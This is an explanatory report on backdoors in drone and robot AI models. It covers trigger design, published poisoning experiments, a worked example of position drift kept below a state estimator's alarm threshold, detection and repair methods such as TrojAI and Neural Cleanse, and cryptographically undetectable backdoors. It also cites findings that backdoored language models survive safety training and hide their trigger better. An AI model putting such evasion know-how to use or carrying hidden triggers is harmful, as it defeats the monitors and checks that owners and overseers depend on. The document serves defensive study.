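| Radio message | A transmitter in range, or the ground station | Almost none for a long, unusual message | No |
| Date or place | Nothing at the time | Every drone that reaches it sets it off | Only if testers change the clock and the coordinates |
| Object in view | The scene, unless the object is already there | High for common objects | Perhaps, for common objects |
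| Wording of an instruction | What the operator types or says | High for common words | Perhaps, for common words |
| The aircraft's own state | Sometimes its surroundings | High if ordinary flying comes close to it | Perhaps, in rough conditions |
| Several together | All of them at once | Low | Very unlikely |

### A message, a date or a place

*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports that users can set a drone's missions, home positions and flight boundaries through MAVLink messages. A backdoor could activate when one of these messages contains a particular unusual value. If that value were 32 bits long, a random value would match it about once in 4.3 billion tries, so neither an accident nor a test flight would be likely to trigger the backdoor.

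The attacker has to get the message to the drone, which is difficult if it is out of range, jammed or flying without a radio link. Message signing would be another obstacle, but *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* notes that operators often leave it off. An attacker in range of a drone that doesn't use signing hardly needs a backdoor to command it. A message trigger would be more useful against a drone with signing turned on, if the hidden code read messages before the signature check or the attacker controlled a trusted ground station.

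A date or place trigger needs no transmission. Rout and Kumar warn that backdoors introduced during manufacture or distribution may stay dormant until something activates them in flight, but they report no experiment. Their argument is more convincing for ordinary code, which can check the date or coordinates, than for a neural network that receives only camera images, though such a network might learn to recognise a landmark.

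Testers can look for date and location triggers in simulation. Testing each day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 runs, and testing each one-kilometre square of the Earth's land takes about 149 million. At one second per run, a thousand computers could cover all the land in under two days, but testing every square on every date would take them about 17 years.

### Everyday objects

Many demonstrations of object triggers have used a conspicuous mark, such as a bright patch, that somebody on site might notice and remove. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) used everyday details instead in *FlowHijack*. They backdoored π0, a vision-language-action model, so that a robot arm failed when a cup in view was upside down or a chosen detail appeared in the background. In one version, the arm locked into a fixed pose. In another, it moved almost normally but with a small, constant error that made the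 gripper miss.

The researchers acted as a dishonest publisher who controls the whole training process, and they poisoned 10% of the demonstrations. They counted every failed task as a success for the attacker. The small-error version gave these results on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Set of tasks | Clean model succeeded | Backdoored model succeeded, no trigger | Failed with the cup upside down | Failed with the background detail |
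|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 85.2% | 82.8% | 64.4% | 88.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 98.8% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8% | 96.0% | 91.1% | 100% |

(The no-trigger column is for the model trained on the cup.)

An owner who tested the model only on ordinary tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong. The failure rates slightly overstate the backdoor's effect, particularly on LIBERO-10, where even the clean model failed about 15% of the time.

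The model had learned the state of the cup fairly precisely. On LIBERO-Goal, moving the upside-down cup, or halving or doubling its size, left the failure rate at 95% or more, but the rate fell to about 10% when the cup stood upright or lay on its side. That is still several times the failure rate without the trigger, so a tester who compared tasks with and without a cup might have become suspicious. Triggers based on an object's state are also harder to train. An older method, BadVLA, made at least 95% of tasks fail with a white patch, but only 11% to 69% with the upside-down cup.

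An and colleagues tested triggers on a real robot arm, including a white bag in the background, a person's plaid shirt and the lid on a cup. They report that the arm consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no percentages.

If the trigger is an object already at the target, the attacker doesn't have to place it, but the owner may also come across it by chance. Distance is also a problem for a drone, because a small object seen from high above may fill only a few pixels. When the researchers shrank the cup to 1% of its original size, the failure rate fell to 21%.

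### A phrase in an instruction

Some robots use a language model to convert typed instructions into commands their control software can execute. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, planted a backdoor in four such models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained each model on about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 37.5%. The backdoor was meant to make the model order a left turn whenever an instruction contained the phrase "robot car", regardless of what the user had asked for.

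It did so about 83% of the time on average, in tests in simulation and on a small physical robot car. The poisoned models still handled more than 93% of ordinary instructions correctly, down from nearly 100% before the poisoning.

The attack reliably made the robot turn left only when the poisoned examples used the exact command format that the robot's software executes. An earlier attempt poisoned the step in which the model described the movement in plain language. The model wrote the wrong movement, but when the software then prompted it for a formatted command, it usually based that command on the user's original words. Somebody who publishes a general-purpose model without knowing the customer's command format might therefore change the model's text without affecting the drone's movements.

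"Robot car" would be a poor trigger because the owner of a robot car will probably type it eventually. A rare phrase would set off the backdoor by accident less often, but the attacker would need a way to get it into the operator's instructions.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried a defence in which a second language model compares each command with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. The attack success rate fell to about 20%, but the response time rose from under one second to eight or nine seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 80 to 90 metres in that time. The delay would matter much less for a mission plan that the operator checks before take-off.

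Trigger phrases may work less well on models that control movement directly from images. An and colleagues found that a clean π0 model largely ignored changes in wording. When given the instruction "put the on the plate", which left out the object, it still picked up the bowl. This is only weak evidence against phrase triggers, because poisoned training could teach a model to respond to a word it would otherwise ignore.

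### The machine's own movement

A trigger can also come from the machine's own sensors, where a filter on messages or camera images would not catch it. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used foot pressure as the trigger in a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. When the robot walked over a patch of small stones or low spikes, its planning model was meant to send it towards a blue cylinder representing a person.

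The difficulty was that starting, stopping and brushing against walls produced similar pressure readings. The researchers therefore collected 124 examples of the real trigger and 1,311 of other bumps, and trained the model to behave normally after the latter. They then tested it on 240 stored situations:

| Situation | Model chose the cylinder |
|---|---|
| Crossing the patch | 61 of 80 (76.25%) |
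| Another kind of bump | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Normal walking | 1 of 80 (1.25%) |

In some full simulations, the robot crossed the patch and then headed for the cylinder, but the researchers did not measure a success rate and have not yet tested a physical robot.

The 7.5% risk of accidental triggering is a serious weakness for an attacker. If every bump carried that risk independently, ten bumps would have a 54% chance of setting off the backdoor, so rough handling during testing could expose it. A drone backdoor that responded to vibration or sharp turns would probably have the same problem, because gusts and hard landings can produce similar readings.

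A robot's past actions are another possible trigger. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that rents out a robot controller based on a language model and keeps the model's instructions secret. One secret instruction was to stop the robot after three particular moves in a row. In simulation, the attack succeeded in every trial but one, in which the robot had already left the room.

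The researchers inserted the three moves into the robot's record themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a robot would make them naturally. With six possible moves, as in the paper's example, there are only 216 sequences of three, and a tester could try them all. There are about 60 million sequences of ten. But this backdoor is a sentence of plain text in the provider's instructions, so an auditor allowed to read them could find it without testing.

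### Several conditions at once

A backdoor that requires two conditions is much less likely to be triggered by accident. If each condition occurs independently in one flight in 100, both occur together in one flight in 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 flights for a 95% chance of encountering both at once.

Training a model to respond only when two conditions are met is harder than writing the same rule in code. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, poisoned 20% of the demonstrations for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and tested it on recordings from a robot arm. The trigger combined a slightly altered reading of the arm's starting pose with a checkerboard pattern over the camera image. On a cube-sorting task, the model produced the attacker's movement in 79% of cases when both were present and in none when only one was. On a pick-and-place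 task, it did so in 43% of cases with both and 46% with only part of the trigger, so it had evidently not learned to require both.

In other versions, one special word in the instruction switched the backdoor on and another switched it off, even though the physical trigger was still present. The "on" word worked in 63% to 71% of cases, and with the "off" word the model never produced the attacker's movement. An attacker could use the "off" word to spare their own side or hide the behaviour from investigators.

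These results come mainly from the first movement the model predicted in 100 stored frames. A demonstration on a physical arm followed a script and did not use a poisoned model. On OpenVLA, a much larger model, success rates ranged from 24% to 55%. Two tests of the model's behaviour also flagged nearly every version on the recordings from the arm. However, one of those tests replays a triggered input, which an owner would have to find first.

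### From a crash to a leak

In their survey of robot safety, Li and colleagues sort the effects of backdoors by the part of the system involved. A backdoor in perception makes the robot misread its surroundings, one in planning biases its plans, and one in action control can cause harmful movements or loss of control. An owner may find it more useful to sort the effects by what would be visible from outside the drone.

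The most obvious thing a backdoor could do is crash the drone. The emergency stop in *Silent Sabotage* only halted a walking robot, but a multicopter falls if its motors stop. A backdoor that keeps the drone from taking off does less damage and may attract less suspicion, because the operator could blame the battery or a bad update. The same backdoor in many drones could ground a whole fleet.

If the drone misreads or ignores objects, it could fly into a cable or mistake a blocked landing pad for a clear one. The error might also leave the flight unaffected. For example, an inspection drone could follow its route correctly but leave a crack out of its report, and nobody could tell from the flight log.

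A backdoor could also leak data without changing the flight. At 20 bytes a second, a half-hour record of the drone's position would be 36 kilobytes, smaller than a typical photograph, and could be hidden among normal telemetry. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists leaks, early failure of components and complete takeover among the possible effects of hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a drone's circuits. But its example appears to be the virus at Creech Air Force Base, which altered no circuit, so the list is better evidence that these effects are possible than that they have occurred.

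A backdoor that lets an attacker command the drone gives them the most freedom, because they can decide later what it should do. Maldrone, which a researcher demonstrated on a Parrot drone in 2015, worked this way. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* describes how an attacker could redirect an unprotected drone with a legitimate command and forge its routine status messages to hide the takeover. On a drone that checks signatures, a backdoor could give an attacker similar control by secretly accepting a second key. The attacker would still need a working link to the aircraft.

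### Why small errors are harder to notice

A crash usually leads someone to examine the wreckage and the logs, but a small error can look like the effect of wind, poor satellite reception or an ordinary mistake by a neural network. Any alarm has to be set to allow for errors like these, so it won't go off if a backdoor causes only errors within the same limits.

An and colleagues compared the fixed-pose and small-error versions of the attack using a filter that rejected any movement ending too far from the target. At the strictest setting tested, 10 centimetres, the fixed-pose version's success rate fell from 100% to 17.8%, while the small-error version still succeeded in 82.2% of cases. That setting barely affected ordinary performance, so a stricter filter might have caught more attacks.

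The researchers had also trained the small-error version to move at normal speeds. Without that training, the arm's speed rose to about three times its usual peak, which a simple speed limit would have caught.

A subtle attack may do no damage, however. A gripper that is slightly off drops the bowl, but a drone one metre off course in open air harms nobody. To do harm, the drone's error has to occur close to an obstacle or keep growing.

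### A drift that stays below the alarm

A drone's state estimator already works out how far each measurement is from its prediction. A monitor can use this difference, called the residual, to watch for false positions. For a single direction, a common monitor follows this rule:

raise an alarm if residual² / *S* > τ

Here *S* is the variance the software expects in the residual when nothing is wrong, and τ is the alarm threshold. Dividing by *S* makes a three-metre residual count for less when the sensors are noisy.

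Setting the threshold very low would cause too many false alarms. *SSD*, an experiment on simulated drone navigation, sets it at 11.1, a value that genuine measurements should exceed about 5% of the time. With one satellite reading a second, that would mean about three false alarms a minute. A practical monitor would need a higher threshold or several suspicious readings in a row, and either would make it easier for a slow drift to go undetected.

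Suppose that a backdoor moves the reported position east by 0.2 metres every second. After ten minutes the total is

0.2 m/s × 600 s = 120 m

The residual never gets anywhere near 120 metres, because the filter keeps adjusting to the false measurements. If it corrects its estimate by a fraction *K* of the residual each second, the residual grows only until the correction matches the drift:

*K* × residual = 0.2 m

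With *K* = 0.2, the residual settles at one metre. If residuals typically vary by two metres without an attack, so that *S* = 4, the drift adds about 1² / 4 = 0.25 to the value that the monitor compares with its threshold, which is far too little to stand out. Meanwhile, the estimate has moved almost 120 metres east, and the controllers have flown the real drone almost 120 metres west of its route. The accelerometers are little help because they measure changes in speed, and a steady drift doesn't change speed after it begins.

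An independent source of position limits the damage. Suppose the drone also compares its camera view with a stored map, which gives its position to within five metres, and raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than ten. The drift reaches ten metres after 50 seconds. If the map position is wrong by five metres in the same direction, the alarm comes after 75 seconds, so the error stops at about 15 metres instead of 120. The check works because it measures the whole accumulated difference, whereas the residual shows only how far the latest measurement is from a prediction that has already drifted. A camera that only estimates movement from one frame to the next would be less useful, because its own errors also accumulate.

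*SSD* tested a more elaborate drift on the state estimator from PX4 and on a variant of it. The trigger was the drone's own motion. The attack falsified position during steady flight and velocity during manoeuvres, when the estimator's predictions are less reliable. The researchers simulated three set paths, and these are the results for the PX4 estimator:

| Path | Duration | Final error without attack | Final error with attack |
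|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20 s | 1.80 m | 5.89 m |
| Spiral | 48 s | 1.78 m | 6.15 m |
| U-shaped | 71 s | 0.95 m | 10.47 m |

On the U-shaped path, the final error works out to an average drift of about 0.15 metres a second, close to the invented figure above. The flights were too short to show whether the error would have kept growing for ten minutes. Only one of the three monitors the researchers tried caught the attack, and it did so on the spiral path after 31 seconds. In earlier work, the same monitor had detected an attack in about 0.3 seconds.

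The attack assumes that the attacker fully knows the drone's navigation algorithm and settings. This is reasonable for an open-source autopilot that a manufacturer has left mostly unchanged, but much less so for a closed one. The researchers also tuned the attack by watching how a monitor responded, so a real attacker would probably need a copy of the target's software to practise on.

An outside attacker must also track the drone, and the researchers put the chance of losing it at more than 73% after a minute of continuous camera tracking. A backdoor inside the drone would avoid this problem because it could read the position and speed directly. The simulation altered the data on its way into the estimator and included no planted software.

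The paper's suggested defence is to adjust the estimator's noise settings during flight, because fixed settings give satellite data too much weight when the drone manoeuvres. Reducing that weight makes the attack less effective but also makes navigation less accurate when the data is genuine.

Extra sensors help only if the attacker cannot falsify them as well. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) found in simulation that other sensors would probably expose false camera images unless the attacker altered every source to fit the drone's physical motion. That would be difficult for a backdoor in a single camera or satellite receiver. A backdoor in the state estimator might not need to falsify the sensors, because it could ignore the disagreement and report that everything was normal. Because PX4's components share memory, even a backdoor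 in a minor driver might be able to do the same, unless the sensors were compared on separate hardware.

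## Can a backdoor in a trained model be found or removed?

Inspectors can sometimes find a backdoor in a trained model, and further training can sometimes weaken one, but no known method can certify that a large neural network has none. In competitions to detect planted backdoors, the best detectors identified nearly all the backdoored models for some kinds of network, but did much worse when the backdoor or the training differed from what their designers had prepared for. Researchers have also proved mathematically that a skilled trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal, although the strongest version of the proof covers only networks much simpler than those in a drone's vision system.

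### What 3,000 clean flights prove

Suppose a company flies a drone 3,000 times without a failure. If every flight independently has the same chance of failure, the company can use the formula for meeting a rare trigger to say with 95% confidence that this chance is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free flights gives roughly the same answer. By that rule, it would take three million flights without a failure to show that a drone fails less than once in a million flights.

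This limit holds only for conditions like those of the test. If none of the company's 3,000 test flights had a chessboard pattern on the landing pad, the results don't measure the failure rate with the pattern. That rate could be 100%, and another 3,000 flights without the pattern would not reveal it.

Testing triggers at random is unlikely to work either. A five-by-five grid of black and white squares has about 34 million possible designs, not counting changes in colour, size or position. The trigger might also be a phrase or a movement. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the model's weights to guide the search.

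### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, works backwards from the model to a likely trigger. It relies on the fact that a small mark may be enough to make a backdoored network call every picture a truck, while doing the same to a clean network would normally mean changing a large part of each picture.

The inspector needs the weights and some clean images, but not the training data. For each label *t* that the network can give, the method looks for a mask *m*, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern *d* to put there. It searches for the pair with the lowest value of

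average loss for label *t* on the altered images + λ × size of *m*

where each altered image is (1 − *m*) × original + *m* × *d*, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small marks. The weights show which small changes to the mark would reduce this total, so the search can improve the mark step by step instead of guessing. The inspector then compares the sizes of the marks across all the labels and looks for one that is unusually small.

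In a network with ten labels, nine might need marks of 64 to 90 pixels and "truck" only 12. Neural Cleanse measures how far each size lies from the median and divides by the typical distance. "Truck" would score about 6.7 and the other labels 1.4 or less, against a usual cut-off of 2. The inspector would conclude that the network probably has a backdoor leading to "truck", and the 12-pixel mark would be a rough copy of the trigger.

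The comparison needs a fair number of labels. A landing-pad classifier that answers only "clear" or "blocked" gives just two numbers to compare, and these are always equally far from their median, so neither can stand out. An inspector would have to compare the marks with those from other landing-pad networks known to be clean.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of this approach for object detectors and language models. These versions generally assume the trigger is small and always looks much the same. They can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. A trigger such as an upside-down cup or a particular sequence of movements would be difficult to find.

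The recovered pattern may also be hard to recognise, making it harder for the owner to work out where a drone might encounter it. In one competition, researchers used image-generating models to clean up recovered triggers and asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. With one team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% a wood-grain texture.

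### How well did detectors do in TrojAI?

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built collections of neural networks, some clean and some backdoored, for a series of competitions. Teams practised on labelled examples, then submitted software that NIST ran offline on its own machines against models the teams had never seen. In later rounds, NIST released fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored one.

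Besides reconstructing triggers, teams trained classifiers to recognise backdoored models from their weights. A typical version works like this:

1. The inspector collects many clean and backdoored models that do similar jobs.
2. A program summarises the weights of each model in a list of numbers, such as the average, the largest value and the spread in each layer.
3. An ordinary classifier learns from these lists which models have backdoors.
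4. The inspector applies the classifier to the suspect model.

This approach does not need to run the suspect model, so it can be very fast. One team's program checked all the models in a round on reinforcement learning in about ten minutes. But the inspector needs suitable reference models, and few organisations have a large collection of backdoored flight networks.

TrojAI measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares one team's results using weight statistics with the best result that the final report lists under trigger reconstruction.

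| Round | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Not listed | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

The object-detection results are encouraging for drones, which often use such networks to find people, vehicles and obstacles. The perfect scores in reinforcement learning are weaker evidence because they came from a simple simulated game in which an agent had to avoid lava. These rounds also predate newer attacks, such as the 2026 floor patch for a wheeled robot. The evaluators built some more realistic backdoors, including one for a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner. When other moving objects flanked or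 followed the robot in a fixed formation, the robot pursued an obstacle instead of its target.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test set where half the models have backdoors, as in one of TrojAI's image rounds, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Nobody knows what share of drone models have backdoors, but it is presumably far below half.

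Some of the false alarms came from shortcuts that a network learns by accident, which the programme called natural Trojans. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may associate grass with cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut too, so the alarm may still be worth investigating, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

The detectors' performance also depended heavily on details of the training, such as how long it lasted and how large each adjustment to the weights was. Larger models were harder to check through their weights, especially when they did a simple job and had spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor. A landing-pad classifier with 15 million weights and two possible answers seems to fit that description.

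Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to find. In the language-model round, four teams scored a perfect 1.00 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In a similar test on models that answer questions, the drop was small, with a median below 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is worrying for drones because a saboteur may be satisfied with a trigger that causes a crash one time in three.

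Reese and colleagues conclude that organisations can reduce the threat but not eliminate it. They judge existing detection methods inadequate for today's large language models, even though their own language-model round produced perfect scores. The two findings are compatible because the competitions excluded models with more than about seven billion weights, and because an attacker can trigger a backdoor with an abstract topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

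### Watching the model while it works

A monitor can also look for unusual activity inside a model during a mission, without first reconstructing the trigger. It needs access to the numbers that pass between the model's layers and enough computing power to process them in time.

*TMT* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models, trained on runs without a trigger. One part learns how the model internally represents a normal scene, and another learns how that representation normally changes from one layer to the next. The monitor raises an alarm when the representation or its change between layers differs too much from what it has learned.

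They fitted the monitor on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, with these results:

| Attack | Hidden behaviour | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Fail the task | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | Pursue the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | Open the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

On a real robot arm with four tasks, the monitor caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

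These are the best published results of this kind for unfamiliar tasks, and a drone will constantly meet unfamiliar scenes. However, at a false-alarm rate of 8.57%, a drone flying ten missions a day would have about six false alarms a week. The monitor also has to flag and confirm a triggered run on a familiar task before it can choose which pair of layers to watch for new tasks, and a drone might not survive its first triggered run. For GoBA and DropVLA, the part of the monitor that watches those layers is the one that detects more of the attacks on unfamiliar tasks.

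Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, try to recover from the trigger as well as detect it. In a normal scene, the model's uncertainty varies from one part of the image to another. They found that with a trigger in view, it became almost uniform. Their defence works in four steps:

1. It measures this pattern of uncertainty and compares it with a few clean runs.
2. If the pattern looks abnormal, it lists small regions of the image that have gained influence in the model's later layers.
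3. It covers each region in turn and checks whether the pattern returns to normal.
4. If covering a region helps, it fills that region in from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model.

This defence reduced BadVLA's attack success rate from 100% to 7.0% on average across four sets of simulated tasks, with 500 runs each. Performance without the trigger changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Simply compressing the image or adding noise had no effect on the attack.

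The method is meant for compact visual triggers. In these experiments, it could cover at most about 6% of the image, and a pattern on a landing pad would soon exceed that as the drone descended. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may fail against attackers who adapt to the defence, triggers that alter the whole image, and triggers that are part of an object in the task. If it fails, the system should stop safely, which is much easier for a robot arm than for an aircraft near the ground.

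Monitors can do better if they are trained on examples of the trigger. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of TrojAI's language models distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an average AUC of 0.935. The AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those that could respond at any later point. Delaying the response might therefore help an attacker avoid detection, besides making the cause harder to trace.

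### Erasing a backdoor

An owner who suspects a model has a backdoor may prefer to repair it, especially if training a replacement would be expensive. Fine-pruning, an early method, runs clean images through the network and records which artificial neurons stay inactive. It removes those neurons, because some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data to restore any lost accuracy.

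A newer method, SEAM, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to damage both its normal skill and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on a small set with correct labels. This restores the normal skill but should not restore the backdoor, because none of the new examples contain the trigger. Both methods require access to the weights and some clean data, but neither requires knowledge of the trigger.

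TrojAI judged repairs by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 94% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 94% to 90%, its fidelity is about 0.75. A repair that removes the backdoor by ruining the model gets a lower fidelity score.

In the image round, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It reduced the attack success rate to 24%, but it also cut the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%. The best method reported by Reese and colleagues adds a second network that corrects the suspect model's internal activity. It cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more, for a fidelity of 0.97 or 0.94 (the report gives both figures). But its developers had trained the second network on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them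 backdoored, so the training data included many examples of the kind of attack it had to repair.

Language models proved much harder to repair. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time in the models it had tried to repair. NIST's own example program scored 0.45. One team cut the attack success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same as guessing.

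Further training may not remove a backdoor and can make it harder to detect. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment cited by Reese and colleagues, found that backdoors in language models survived standard safety training. Training the models on deliberately difficult inputs sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better. In robotics, Fu and colleagues tested INFUSE, an attack that places a backdoor in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes.

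Repair is much easier once someone knows the trigger. *TMT* used matching scenes with and without the trigger to train a backdoored model to move in the triggered scene as it did in the clean one. With the trigger present, the robot then completed 92.2% to 95.5% of its original tasks, and its success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2%. This would help a drone maker after an attack, but only if investigators had identified the trigger.

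### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for signs that a backdoor happens to leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves none. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

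Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects firmware updates. The trainer keeps a private key *k* and builds the matching public key *K* into the model. The model treats each input as a message *m* and some extra digits *z*, which could be the least noticeable digits of the data. If *g* is the honest model, the backdoored model *f* gives

*f(m, z)* = the attacker's answer, if *z* is a valid signature of *m* under *K*,
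*f(m, z)* = *g(m, z)*, otherwise.

The attacker can trigger the backdoor on almost any input by replacing *z* with the signature sign(*k*, *m*), which changes the input only slightly. Without *k*, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so an inspector could test the model for years and see only normal outputs.

This is a black-box guarantee, which means it protects the backdoor from an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An inspector with the weights still cannot feasibly produce a trigger, but may notice that the network contains components for checking signatures, which a landing-pad classifier without a backdoor would not need. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide these components in this construction.

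The signature would also be difficult to deliver through a drone's camera, because changes in light, distance and focus would alter the digits. The researchers note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some changes. It would be easier to deliver the signature in a digital input, such as a mission file that the model reads. If investigators found a file with a working signature after a crash, they could replay it, but they could not use it to make a different file that triggers the backdoor.

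The white-box guarantee is far stronger and applies to far fewer models. Here the inspector can have all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell a backdoored model from an honest one. The main proof covers a method called random Fourier features, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

The method draws the numbers *g* and *b* at random and trains only the weights *w*. A malicious trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer chooses each *g* so that adding a secret pattern *s* to the input shifts *g*·*x* by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Every cosine then changes sign, so the total does too, and "blocked" becomes "clear". Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that some modern encryption depends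 on being hard.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer. The vision networks on drones have many layers, and training normally adjusts all or most of them. The researchers present the white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a trainer can rebuild any neural network, with little increase in size, so that ordinary fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. A backdoor triggered by a digital signature would therefore survive fine-tuning in such a network. However, an owner who fine-tuned a model and found that no weights had changed would have good reason to be suspicious.

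### Is the proof a reason to give up?

A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

One example is a program *P* that should add or subtract numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like a clock, but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks *P* for three results: *x* + *u*, *y* − *u*, and the sum of those two answers. The random number cancels out, so the final answer is *x* + *y* if all three steps are right. This avoids asking *P* for *x* + *y* directly, which the attacker may have sabotaged. Each attempt succeeds at least 61% of the time (0.85³), and taking the most common answer from many attempts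 makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for models when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. These methods need no access to the model's weights. No one knows of such a formula for whether a photograph shows a clear landing pad, so the methods cannot yet clean a drone's vision model. They might suit simpler parts of a drone, such as a small network that predicts battery life.

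Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input, is easier to apply to images. It can defeat a backdoor whose trigger changes the input only very slightly. But an attacker who expects this defence can use a larger trigger or corrupt the answers for all the nearby inputs too.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker's backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a class of models is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of models rich enough to hide a program's workings completely (obfuscation). The result suggests that a drone restricted to simpler models could be easier to defend,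 though less capable.

The cryptographic constructions also assume an attacker with unusual control over the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. Such an attacker relies on ordinary training to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

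Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy enough for the attack to work, the defender could reconstruct it. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This is good news about a dishonest image supplier, but the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are usually missing before an attack. The result also concerns learning the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It doesn't cover a contractor who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, tampers with the random numbers or optimises the training images to suit a secret rule.

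The proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore rules out a universal test for backdoors, but ordinary inspection is still useful. Every backdoor in the published robot experiments came from some form of training on altered examples or instructions, and methods like those in TrojAI have a fair chance against many such attacks. A state that controls the company training a military drone's model could instead use the signature construction, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider simple enough that it could be practical. A buyer who cannot see the weights would have no way to test for it.

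### What can a drone buyer check?

How much a buyer can find out depends mainly on what the manufacturer hands over.

| What the buyer has | Useful checks | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drone | Flights and staged scenes with likely triggers | Any trigger that nobody thinks to stage |
| The model, for queries only | Millions of simulated inputs | Rare triggers, including any signature |
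| The weights and some clean images | Trigger reconstruction, monitoring of internal activity, pruning and fine-tuning | Unusual triggers and carefully hidden backdoors |
| The weights, training data and training program | All of these, plus a review of the data and independent retraining | Altered examples that look honest |

A buyer who has the model's weights should also compare the network's structure with the published design it is supposed to follow. Reese and colleagues consider this comparison fairly straightforward, and it could expose a backdoor that someone built in as an extra component.

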